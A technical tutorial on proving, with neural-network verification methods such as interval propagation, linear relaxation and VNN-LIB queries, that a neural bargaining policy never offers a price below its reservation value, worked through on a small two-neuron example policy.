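# Proving that a neural bargaining policy never offers below its reservation value

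## What has to be proved, and a small policy to prove it on

Output-range analysis computes an interval that contains every output a neural network can produce for inputs in a stated region. It is usually applied to image classification and automatic control. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a controller whose out-of-range output could lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. The same computation applies to a network that bargains over a price. No offer can fall below the lower end of the interval, so a seller can compare that number with the lowest price it would accept.

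### Reservation values and offers

A reservation value is the worst price at which a party would still make a deal, meaning the lowest a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. It usually follows from the party's best alternative. A seller who can get 52 from a dealer, for example, gains nothing by selling to someone else for 50. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) uses for its experiments a bargaining exercise from graduate business classes about the sale of a used car. The seller cannot go below $12,500, the buyer cannot go above $13,500, and each keeps its limit private. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $1,000 between the limits is the surplus they divide.

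In a deal at price p, the seller gains p minus its reservation value, and the buyer gains its own reservation value minus p. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents, uses these formulas. If a seller offers a price below its reservation value and the buyer accepts, the seller's gain is negative, and it would have done better to walk away.

A bargaining program's policy is the rule that turns the current state of the talks into the program's next move. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a policy as a map from information states to actions, where the information state holds the history of offers, the agent's private information (including its reservation value) and its beliefs about the other side. The rule can be a handwritten formula or a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training.

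*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) presents a buyer of the second sort, which haggles with several sellers at once over a second-hand laptop. The buyer's state has seven attributes, including the best offer so far, the time left and its own reservation price. One function picks the kind of move, such as accepting, leaving or making a counter-offer, and a separate function computes the price of any counter-offer.

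The claim to prove for a seller is that the policy offers at least the seller's reservation value at every state in a stated set. For a buyer, the claim is that no offer exceeds the buyer's reservation value. Any method that proves the first can prove the second by reversing the inequality and checking the upper end of the output interval instead of the lower. In the laptop market, where the buyer's reservation price lies between 500 and 550, the formula that Bagga and colleagues give for the counter-offer places it between the buyer's opening price and reservation price. The formula specifies where the price should lie, but whether a particular trained network stays within that limit at every state is a separate question.

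### Why tests cannot settle the claim

Developers already discourage offers below the reservation value during training. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to sell one product to several buyers and penalise it whenever it proposes or agrees to a price below its private cost. Such a penalty makes breaches rarer in the situations covered in training, but it does not limit what the model does in other situations.

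Developers also test their agents. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 language-model agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations and measured, among other things, the share with a critical violation, a class that includes breaches of the agent's own reservation value. If an agent completed all 1,800 without a critical violation, a tester could be 95% confident, by the standard statistical argument, that its true violation rate was below about 1 in 600 for negotiations from the same simulator. A firm that ran 100,000 such negotiations could still see more than 150 violations.

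The caveat about the simulator matters more in bargaining than in most uses of a network because the buyer's bids are part of the input, and the buyer chooses them. If an odd bid makes the seller's program drop its price too far, a buyer who happens to find that bid can repeat it, however rare it was in the tests.

Running more tests cannot prove that a policy never offers below its reservation value, because there are effectively infinitely many inputs and nobody can check them all. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, makes this point. Take a seller with reservation value 52 whose network offers 60 at every bid except in a strip one thousandth as wide as the range of possible bids. Inside the strip, the offer falls to 50 and rises back to 60. A network with three neurons can produce that shape. The offer is below 52 only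 in the middle fifth of the strip, so a random bid has a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing there. A thousand random tests would miss the breach about four times in five, and ten thousand would still miss it about one time in seven.

### Networks, regions and verdicts

The networks are built from neurons called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The neuron is on when z is positive and passes through unchanged, and off when z is negative and becomes zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. A final weighted sum gives the network's output, in this case a single price.

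Dutta and colleagues note that a network built this way computes a continuous, piecewise affine function. Nearly all the methods rely on this property. The input space divides into pieces, and within each piece the output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. The formula depends only on which neurons are on, so it can change only at the borders between pieces, where some neuron switches on or off.

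The input region is the set of inputs that the claim covers. In the simplest case it is a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The output range is the interval from the lowest to the highest output over that region. Since finding its exact ends can take a lot of computation, Dutta and colleagues ask for an interval that contains every output and overshoots the true extremes by no more than a chosen tolerance. For a policy whose offers run from 60 to 70, the interval from 59.9 to 70.1 would be correct at a tolerance of 0.1.

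A proof that the policy never offers below its reservation value doesn't need the exact minimum offer, because a sound lower bound can be enough. *Fast and Complete* (2020) defines a sound lower bound as a number that the output never falls below anywhere in the region. The bound may be far below the true minimum. For example, zero is a sound lower bound for a policy that never offers less than 60, but it doesn't prove that the policy respects a reservation value of 52. Any sound lower bound of 52 or more does prove this, and is called a certified floor.

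An attempt to prove the claim can end with one of three verdicts:

- Proved: some sound lower bound is at least the reservation value.
- Broken: the method has found a counterexample, an actual input in the region at which the policy offers too little. Anybody can confirm it by running the network on that input.
- Undecided: the method has stopped without either. A sound lower bound of 45 for a reservation value of 52 gives this verdict, and it leaves open whether the policy is safe.

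The survey by Liu and colleagues uses the names "holds", "violated" and "unknown" for the same three outcomes, but "broken" in the list above requires a concrete counterexample, while "violated" sometimes does not. Some programs in the survey work with an enlarged version of the output range and report "violated" when that version crosses the limit, even though the true range may not.

A sound method gives the verdict "proved" only when the claim is true. A complete method, as defined in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), also proves the claim whenever it is true and returns a counterexample whenever it is false. A seller cannot do without soundness, but it can accept an incomplete method, which at worst leaves a question unanswered.

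### Policy A

Policy A is a seller with reservation value 52 and a network of two neurons. It is untrained, and its weights are round numbers that keep the arithmetic short. It has two inputs. The first, x1, is the buyer's latest bid, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest bid in the range and 1 is the highest. The second, x2, is the share of the bargaining time that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the deadline. Real designs need not have many more inputs. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts the offer, the time step and public knowledge as the only inputs that an end-to-end neural negotiator requires. The input region is the box where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1.

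The network computes

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

offer = 60 + 10 h1 − 20 h2

For example, if the bid is 0.8 and 0.4 of the time is left, h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0.4, so the offer is 60 + 12 − 8 = 64.

The minus sign in front of h2 puts the seller at risk because it lets the second neuron lower the offer. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, that neuron reaches its maximum of 1 and takes 20 off the price, which on its own would bring the offer down to 40. Comparing the bid with the time left is enough to determine whether a drop like this can happen.

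If x1 ≤ x2, then x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so h2 = 0 and the offer is 60 + 10 h1. A ReLU output is never negative, so the offer is at least 60. Also, 2x1 − x2 = x1 + (x1 − x2) ≤ x1 ≤ 1, so h1 is at most 1 and the offer is at most 70.

Now suppose that x1 is at least x2. Both sums are zero or positive, both ReLUs let them through, and the offer becomes

60 + 10(2x1 − x2) − 20(x1 − x2) = 60 + 20x1 − 10x2 − 20x1 + 20x2 = 60 + 10x2.

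The offer does not depend on the bid, because the part of h1 that depends on the bid adds back whatever h2 subtracts. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, h2 subtracts 20, h1 equals 2 and adds 20, and the offer is 60. As x2 increases from 0 to 1, the offer rises from 60 to 70.

Policy A offers 60 at x1 = x2 = 0 and 70 at x1 = x2 = 1, so its output range is exactly 60 to 70 and the claim holds by a margin of 8. The policy is simple but sensible. It asks for more when a buyer has bid high with plenty of time left, and comes down to 60 as the deadline nears.

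The same result, sorted by which neurons are on, looks like this:

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up to half of x2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| x1 between half of x2 and x2 | 2x1 − x2 | 0 | 60 + 20x1 − 10x2 |
| x1 at least x2 | 2x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | 60 + 10x2 |

Two neurons allow four on/off combinations. The missing one, h1 off and h2 on, would need a bid larger than x2 but no larger than half of x2, which is impossible when neither input is negative.

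Checking the combinations one by one is a valid general method. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) uses it to compute the exact output set of a network, layer by layer, as a union of many-sided pieces. But n neurons have 2 to the power n combinations, which for 300 neurons is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of them never occur, as in policy A, but the rest are still too many to check by hand. A single layer of 300 neurons can cut a two-input space into as many as 45,151 pieces. With seven inputs, one for each of the laptop buyer's attributes, the maximum is about 41 trillion, and each piece would need its own search for the lowest offer. Computer programs avoid much of this work, but finding the exact minimum is in general NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the worst networks.

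### The limits of the claim

The proof for policy A applies only to a fixed network. If anyone changes a weight, the proof has to be repeated for the new policy. This is a drawback because, as the 2020 paper on multi-issue bargaining notes, one advantage of a neural agent is that it can adapt during play. It also matters to a seller who wants to show the proof to a buyer as a commitment, which is a restriction on the seller's later choices that the buyer can see and the seller cannot undo at will.

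The network must also be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same offer. Bagga and colleagues' training method produces a policy of this type. Language models such as those in *TERMS-Bench* differ because their input is text of varying length instead of numbers within fixed ranges, and they usually pick their words partly at random.

The proof assumes that every input lies inside the box. Suppose that talks using Policy A overrun and the software feeds the network a negative share of time remaining instead of stopping the clock at zero. The formula 60 + 10x2 still applies whenever the bid is at least x2, and at x2 = −0.9 it gives an offer of 51, which is below the seller's reservation value. The proof remains correct because −0.9 lies outside the box.

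Within the box, however, the claim needs no model of how the talks unfold, because it covers every state separately and therefore every sequence of bids and offers whose states stay inside. It does not cover the decision to accept. A seller whose offers never fall below 52 can still lose money if a separate function accepts a buyer's bid of 45, so that function needs its own check. The arithmetic above is also exact, whereas a computer rounds. Liu and colleagues exclude the effects of rounding on the verification programs from their survey. These effects are unlikely to matter for policy A, which has 8 to spare, but they could matter for a policy whose lowest offer is right at its limit.

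## Writing the offer floor as a question a verifier can answer

Policy A has only two neurons, so a few lines of algebra settled its claim. For a larger network the seller needs a verifier, a program that takes a trained network and a property and searches for an input that breaks the property. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, give a typical property, that the output is above a threshold k whenever each input value lies within its limits. The verifier checks this by looking for an input within the limits that gives an output of k or less. If none exists, the property holds.

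It is convenient to move the threshold to zero. Define the margin as the offer minus the reservation value. The claim "the policy never offers below 52" then becomes "the lowest margin over the box is at least zero". For policy A the margin is

margin = 60 + 10 h1 − 20 h2 − 52 = 8 + 10 h1 − 20 h2.

Only the constant has changed, so verification takes no more work than before. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example in the MATLAB documentation, does the same thing with 45 networks that give steering advice to aircraft. One requirement is that a particular score never falls below −1500 in a given region. The MATLAB function in the example can only prove that one output is always larger than the others, so the example adds a last layer with two outputs, the score plus 1500 and a constant zero. The function then proves for all 45 networks that the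 zero is never the larger output.

Making sure that the margin contains the right quantity is harder, because a network's output is often not the price the buyer sees.

### From the raw output to a price

Networks usually train better on small numbers than on prices, so a designer may have the network output a number s between 0 and 1 and then convert it to a price. If the price is 40 + 60s, the floor of 52 corresponds to s = 0.2, and the margin is 60s − 12. The seller can add this conversion to the network as a last layer, or leave the network unchanged and check whether s ever falls below 0.2.

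The inequality can change direction when the floor on the offer is rewritten as a bound on the network's output. Suppose the network produces a discount d and the price is 100 − 60d. The offer stays at or above a reservation value of 52 only if d never exceeds 0.8, so the seller needs an upper bound on the network's output.

Many networks keep s between 0 and 1 by ending with a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of the last weighted sum z. Its curve is awkward for methods that rely on straight pieces. But the sigmoid always rises with z, so s is at least 0.2 exactly when z is at least ln(0.25), or about −1.386. The seller can therefore drop the sigmoid and check z against that number. Dethise and colleagues similarly remove a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, and compare the scores directly, because the option with the highest score also has the highest probability.

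Rounding also moves the threshold. If the reservation value is 52 and the software rounds every price down to a multiple of 5, a network output of 54.90 becomes an offer of 50, which is too low. The network therefore has to output at least 55, which raises the threshold by 3. In general, the new threshold is the lowest price on the grid that is at or above the reservation value. The increase is always smaller than one step of the grid, and it is zero if the reservation value is itself on the grid. With whole-number prices, for example, an output of 52.90 becomes an offer of 52, so the threshold stays at 52.

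Rounding prices to a coarse grid can push offers below the reservation value even when the policy's outputs are proven to stay well above it. Policy A produces prices from 60 to 70, but if the software rounds them down to a multiple of 25, every offer is 50.

Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 puts the threshold at 52.5. Python's built-in rounding sends exact halves to the nearest even whole number, so 52.5, which is 10.5 steps of 5, rounds to 10 steps, or 50. The seller therefore has to prove that the output is strictly above 52.5. A similar correction applies if the software clamps the price to a fixed minimum, because the claim is then about the price after the clamp.

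### A reservation value that changes

So far the reservation value has been a constant. A seller with many items would rather train one network that takes the reservation value r as an input, as Bagga and colleagues do for their laptop buyer. The claim is then that the offer is at least r for every state and every value of r in the box.

Comparing the lowest offer with the highest reservation value is sound, but it can reject safe policies. For example, a policy that always offers r + 5, with its reservation value r between 45 and 58, never offers below r. It still fails the comparison, because its lowest offer is 50 and the highest reservation value is 58. The policy offers 50 only when r = 45, so the comparison pairs two values that never occur together.

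Subtracting r from the offer inside the network fixes this, because the verifier then bounds the difference at each state. A designer can carry r through the hidden layers with one extra neuron in each, since ReLU(r) = r when r is not negative, and subtract it in an added last layer. If the network receives r rescaled, say as q = (r − 45)/13, the last layer must subtract 45 + 13q. For the policy above, the difference is always 5. For a buyer, the last layer computes r minus the offer.

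### Offers with several issues

Some agents bargain over several things at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an offer is a list of three numbers between 0 and 1, one for each issue. A package that gives the agent shares o1, o2 and o3 has utility o1 + 2 o2 + 3 o3, which is at most 6. The agent's reservation value, or reserve, is then a utility instead of a price.

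The quantity to bound is therefore the utility of the whole package. Suppose an agent values three issues at 1, 2 and 3, has a reserve of 2.5, and always keeps all of the first issue, a share t of the second and a share 1 − t of the third. Its package is worth 1 + 2t + 3(1 − t) = 4 − t, which is never below 3. Bounding each issue separately gives lowest shares of 1, 0 and 0, which are worth only 1, so the agent appears able to offer below its reserve. Adding a last layer with weights 1, 2 and 3 and bias −2.5 makes the network output the margin above the reserve, which has a true minimum of 0.5.

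The same study multiplies a deal's utility by a discount factor for each round that passes, up to a deadline of 20 rounds. If the reserve applies to the discounted utility and the factor is 0.9, a package in round 5 has to be worth 2.5/0.9⁴, or about 3.81, before discounting. Time is an input to the network, so the discounted utility is a product of two changing quantities rather than a weighted sum. Fixing the round removes this problem, but each round then needs a separate question with its own threshold. From round 10 onwards the threshold is above 6, which no package can reach, so the agent should leave.

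Utilities that are not weighted sums are harder. If a warranty is worth more to a buyer who also gets early delivery, the last layer needs a nonlinear term, and the verifier has to support that term.

### Prices from a list

Other policies choose from a fixed list of prices. The network gives each price a score, and the software offers the price with the highest score, a rule called argmax. Suppose the prices are 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65, and the reservation value is 52. Then 45 and 50 are forbidden, and the claim to verify is that neither ever gets the highest score.

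This takes one comparison for each forbidden price. For 50, the seller has to prove that the highest score among 55, 60 and 65 is always above the score for 50. Proving that 55 always beats 50 would be enough, but a safe policy may not have that property, since in some states 60 may beat 50 when 55 does not. The maximum of two scores a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), as MathWorks notes, so a few added ReLUs compute the highest allowed score exactly. The inequality should be strict unless the software breaks ties in favour of the higher price.

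The aircraft example contains requirements of this form. One is that a network must not advise "Clear-of-Conflict", meaning no turn is needed, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement held for 42 of the 45 networks and failed for the other three.

Dethise and colleagues aim to let engineers with no training in verification write such properties from four building blocks: a variable is constant, lies in a range, belongs to a set of values, or is the largest of several. Their main example is Pensieve, a network with about 110,000 parameters that chooses one of six quality levels for the next few seconds of a video. Other researchers had noticed in recorded sessions that Pensieve hardly ever chose the 1200 Kbps level. Dethise and colleagues described conditions that should favour that level, including a connection at exactly that speed, and proved that Pensieve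 never gave it the highest score under those conditions.

Pensieve still sometimes chooses 1200 Kbps because it draws its choice at random, with higher-scoring levels more likely. A seller that drew its prices this way could offer 45 even if 45 never had the highest score. The same applies to continuous prices. The agent in *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws its offers from a probability distribution whose mean the network computes, and a bound on that mean does not bound the offer.

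### The bids that the seller accepts

A floor on offers does not stop the seller from accepting a bid of 45, so the acceptance rule needs a separate property.

The multi-issue agent uses one network to make offers and another, trained separately, to decide whether to accept the opponent's offers. The acceptance network takes the opponent's offer and the time, and outputs one score for accepting and one for rejecting. Because the networks are separate, a bound on the offer network does not restrict the acceptance network.

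The agent's training reward is the utility of the package if it reaches a deal in time and −1 if it does not, so it does better to accept a worthless package than to let the talks fail. This does no harm in the study, because the reserve is 0 and no package is worth less. With a reserve of 2.5, the agent would learn from the same reward to accept packages worth less than its reserve near the deadline.

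For a single price, the acceptance property is that the score for rejecting is higher than the score for accepting whenever the bid is below 52. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and the region is the part of the box with bids below 52. If bids run from 30 to 80 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1 for the network, that part ends at 0.44. The software must also choose the action with the higher score instead of drawing one at random, because a random draw could accept a bad bid even when the score for accepting is low.

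With several issues, the region is the set of bids in the box whose weighted sum is below the reserve. The seller can describe it by adding one linear condition on the inputs.

A handwritten rule can make the second proof unnecessary. If the seller accepts a bid only when it is at least as high as the offer the policy would otherwise make next, a floor of 52 on offers is also a floor on accepted bids. The remaining proof then has to cover the state at which the software computes that next offer, which may be one time step later.

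### The files, and the query for policy A

Most verifiers read two files, one for the network and one for the property. The standard formats are ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a graph of standard operations, so that a model trained in one program can run in another. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of VNN-LIB, which borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, an established language for logic solvers.

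Demarchi and colleagues list the ONNX operations that this version supports, including weighted sums, ReLU, sigmoid and softmax. Rounding is not on the list, which is a good reason to handle a price grid by moving the threshold. Their example property requires a cruise controller with three inputs to keep the acceleration between −3 and 1. A seller's floor has the same form but only the lower limit.

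A common mistake is to write the desired property in the file instead of its violation. In the field's annual contest, a property file describes a counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input fits the description, the claim is proved. A seller who wrote "the offer is at least 52" would get "satisfiable" as soon as the verifier found one acceptable offer, and would learn almost nothing. For the cruise controller, the file has to describe an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

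Under the contest rules, when verifiers disagree, the one that claims a breach has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version of the language in December 2025. According to Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the first version had no formal grammar, and verifiers had come to read mutually incompatible variants of it. In the new version, after a line that gives the version number, the query for policy A is:

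```
(declare-network policyA
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0,0] 52.0))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output. Indices start from zero, so X[0,0] is the bid x1 and X[0,1] is the remaining time x2. The next four lines describe the box, and the last line describes a breach. The assertions must all hold at once, so the query is satisfiable only if some input in the box leads to an offer below 52. Since policy A never offers less than 60, the correct answer is "unsatisfiable". With 65 in place of 52, it would be "satisfiable", and the verifier could return the input x1 = 0, x2 = 0, where the offer is 60.

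The last line uses "<" because an offer of exactly 52 is allowed. With "<=", a policy whose lowest offer was exactly 52 would fail the check even though it satisfies the claim.

The language can also express some of the variations above without an added layer. If the network took the reservation value as a third input, in the same units as the price, the last line could be (assert (< Y[0,0] X[0,2])). A query can also declare several networks, so it can cover the offer and acceptance networks together and check, for example, whether the agent ever accepts a bid below the counter-offer it would have made. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to differ in what they support, and the new standard lets each one report what it can handle.

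The word "real" in the declarations lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Roy and colleagues warn that the answer may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs, because computers round numbers. Declaring the type as float32 instead makes the query about 32-bit arithmetic, but many verifiers still reason in real numbers.

The user supplies the ONNX file when starting the verifier, and the query does not identify it, so the same query can be reused after the seller retrains the policy. For the same reason, a printed query and the word "unsatisfiable" prove nothing about a particular seller without a record of the network file. Roy and colleagues recommend also recording the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, because ONNX changes over time and has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been writing one for part of the format since 2024,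 but has not announced a release date.

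## Fast lower bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

Since checking every on/off combination takes too long for a large network, most verifiers start by computing a sound lower bound on the offer. Computing the crudest bound takes about as long as computing two offers, while the tightest can require solving an optimisation problem for every neuron.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method is interval propagation. It works through the network layer by layer and gives every neuron a lowest and a highest value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. For a layer of weighted sums with weights W and biases b, the rules are

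new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radii always add up, because each input might be off in the direction that does the most damage. ReLU is simpler. Its output never falls when its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

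In policy A, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The first neuron's sum, 2x1 − x2, has centre 0.5 and radius 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it lies between −1 and 2. The second neuron's sum, x1 − x2, lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h1 is between 0 and 2 and h2 is between 0 and 1. The offer has centre 60 + 10 × 1 − 20 × 0.5 = 60 and radius 10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so it lies between 40 and 80.

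The true range is 60 to 70, so the interval is correct but four times as wide as it needs to be. Its lower end of 40 is below the reservation value of 52, so the verdict is "undecided".

Computing the centres takes one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the network from input to output. Computing the radii takes about one more, and Gowal and colleagues put the total at about two forward passes.

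The lower bound of 40 comes from combining h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, a combination no input produces. The second neuron, h2, reaches 1 only when the bid is 1 and no time is left, and h1 is then 2. Both neurons depend on the same bid and time, but the intervals keep only the extremes of each neuron, so the last step pairs the lowest h1 with the highest h2.

Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by merging the property into the last layer before computing any bounds. This helps with a policy that picks the highest-scoring price from a list. Suppose a neuron h lies between 0 and 1, the score for a price of 55 is 3h + 1, and the score for a forbidden price of 50 is 2h. If we bound the scores separately, the score for 55 can be as low as 1 and the score for 50 as high as 2, so we can't rule out the policy picking 50. But the score for 55 minus the score for 50 is h + 1, which is at least 1, so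 the policy never picks 50.

### Cutting the input box into smaller boxes

Interval propagation gives better results on small boxes. If the seller halves the range of each input of policy A, there are four boxes, and interval propagation can bound the offer in each one:

| Bid x1 | Time left x2 | Interval floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 45 |
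| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 50 |

The floor for the whole region is the lowest of the four, so it rises from 40 to 45. With sixteen equal boxes it rises to 52.5, which proves the claim. Once the boxes have side s of one half or less, the floor is 60 − 30s, so each halving of the side halves the gap between the floor and the true minimum of 60.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, prove that something similar holds for every network of this kind. They define the excess width as the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true output range. Their theorem is that

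excess width ≤ γ × width of the input box

where the width of a box is the length of its longest side. The constant γ is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, multiplied once per layer by the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. If the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights, policy A has sizes 3 and 30, so γ is 90. For a box with side 0.25, the theorem allows an excess width of up to 22.5. In the boxes where both neurons are always on, the actual excess is 15.

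Since γ is fixed once the network is trained, only smaller boxes can lower this limit. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each range into four takes 16 boxes for two inputs and 16,384 for the seven attributes in the laptop buyer's state. Extra layers add factors to γ, which is one reason bounds get worse with depth.

Xiang and colleagues cut boxes only where needed. Their algorithm computes the output interval for a box and discards the box if the interval contains no forbidden outputs. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tests both halves. If a box becomes smaller than a chosen tolerance and still fails, the algorithm stops and returns "uncertain". In policy A, the box with low bids and plenty of time already has a lower bound of 60 after the first cut, so only the other three need cutting again, and 13 boxes are enough instead of 16.

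The reduction can be much larger. For a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, the algorithm needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds, while an earlier method that divided the whole region evenly needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds. For a network that predicts the position of a robotic arm, the algorithm needed 15 boxes instead of 729.

### The triangle around an unstable neuron

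The box with the lowest interval floor, where the bid is at least 0.5 and the time left is at most 0.5, has no unstable neurons because both are always on. The offer there is exactly 60 + 10x2, so it never falls below 60. Interval propagation still gives a floor of 45 because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, whereas linear relaxation keeps each neuron's formula in terms of x1 and x2.

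For a neuron that is always on or always off, the formula is exact. An unstable neuron needs an approximation. Suppose its sum z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of h = ReLU(z) is flat from the point (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners. Two of its sides give the lower limits

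h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

The third side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and it gives the upper limit

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, trace this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers, and show that no smaller convex set contains the neuron's graph. For the second neuron of policy A, l is −1 and u is 1, so

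h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2.

The bound is exact at both ends of the interval and loosest in the middle. When x1 = x2, the neuron's true value is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows any value up to 0.5.

### The backward pass

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods published in 2018 and 2019, turn these triangles into a bound on the output without using an optimisation program. They work backwards from the offer to the inputs:

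1. Find an interval from l to u for the sum that enters each neuron. For the first layer, the interval rules give the exact limits.
2. Choose one lower line and one upper line for each neuron. For a stable neuron, both are the exact formula. For an unstable one, the upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ z if u is greater than the distance of l from zero, and h ≥ 0 otherwise.
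3. Write the offer as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line.
4. Replace each z with its own weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the inputs are left.
5. Set each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative.

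No replacement in step 3 can make the expression larger than the true offer, so the final number is a sound lower bound.

In policy A, h1 has a positive weight and needs a lower line. Its sum runs from −1 to 2, so the rule in step 2 chooses h1 ≥ 2x1 − x2. The second neuron has a negative weight, so it takes the upper line (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Then

offer ≥ 60 + 10(2x1 − x2) − 20(x1 − x2 + 1)/2

= 60 + 20x1 − 10x2 − 10x1 + 10x2 − 10

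= 50 + 10x1.

The bid is never negative, so the lower bound is 50. This is 10 higher than the bound from interval propagation on the same box, because the x2 terms cancel and so do most of the x1 terms, but it is still 2 below the reservation value.

The method gains more when the seller also cuts the box. With the same four boxes as before, the backward pass gives floors of 55, 60, 60 and 60. The lowest of these, 55, is the floor for the whole region, which proves the claim with four boxes where the interval method took sixteen of equal size.

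Policy A has only one layer of ReLUs, so the first step is easy. In a deeper network, the interval for each neuron in a later layer needs two extra backward passes, one for the lower end and one for the upper end. A network with three layers of 100 neurons needs 400 extra passes. Salman and colleagues note that a large network can have millions of such sub-problems, so a method that needs no optimisation program for any of them is useful.

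### Choosing the slope of the lower line

The upper line is always the top of the triangle, but the lower line can vary. The bound h ≥ αz is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), CROWN and DeepPoly pick the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. For the first neuron of policy A, the area is 3 with slope 0 and 1.5 with slope 1, so they pick slope 1.

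The choice can matter a lot. With slope 0 for h1, the same calculation gives

offer ≥ 60 − 10(x1 − x2 + 1) = 50 − 10x1 + 10x2,

and the floor falls to 40, no better than interval propagation. The smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the area doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

Alpha-CROWN optimises the slopes. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. It first computes an interval for each neuron's sum, then replaces the ReLUs with a family of linear lower bounds, one for each setting of the slopes. Finally, it carries those bounds back through the network and searches for the slopes that give the highest lower bound. Every setting gives a valid bound, so a program can stop the search at any time.

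For policy A, a slope of α on the first neuron gives

offer ≥ 50 + (20α − 10)x1 + (10 − 10α)x2.

If α is at least one half, neither coefficient is negative, so the lowest value is 50, at x1 = x2 = 0. If α is smaller, the coefficient of x1 is negative and the floor drops below 50. Optimising the slopes therefore cannot raise the floor above 50.

It does improve the upper bound on the offers. Here h1 takes its upper line, (2/3)(2x1 − x2 + 1), and h2 takes a lower line with slope α, so

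offer ≤ 66.7 + (13.3 − 20α)x1 + (20α − 6.7)x2.

The standard rule uses slope 0 for h2, which gives an upper bound of 80, and slope 1 gives the same bound. Any slope between one third and two thirds gives 73.3, much closer to the true maximum of 70. The upper bound doesn't help prove this seller's claim, but a buyer needs one because its offers must not go too high. Upper bounds are also used inside deeper networks to determine which neurons are unstable.

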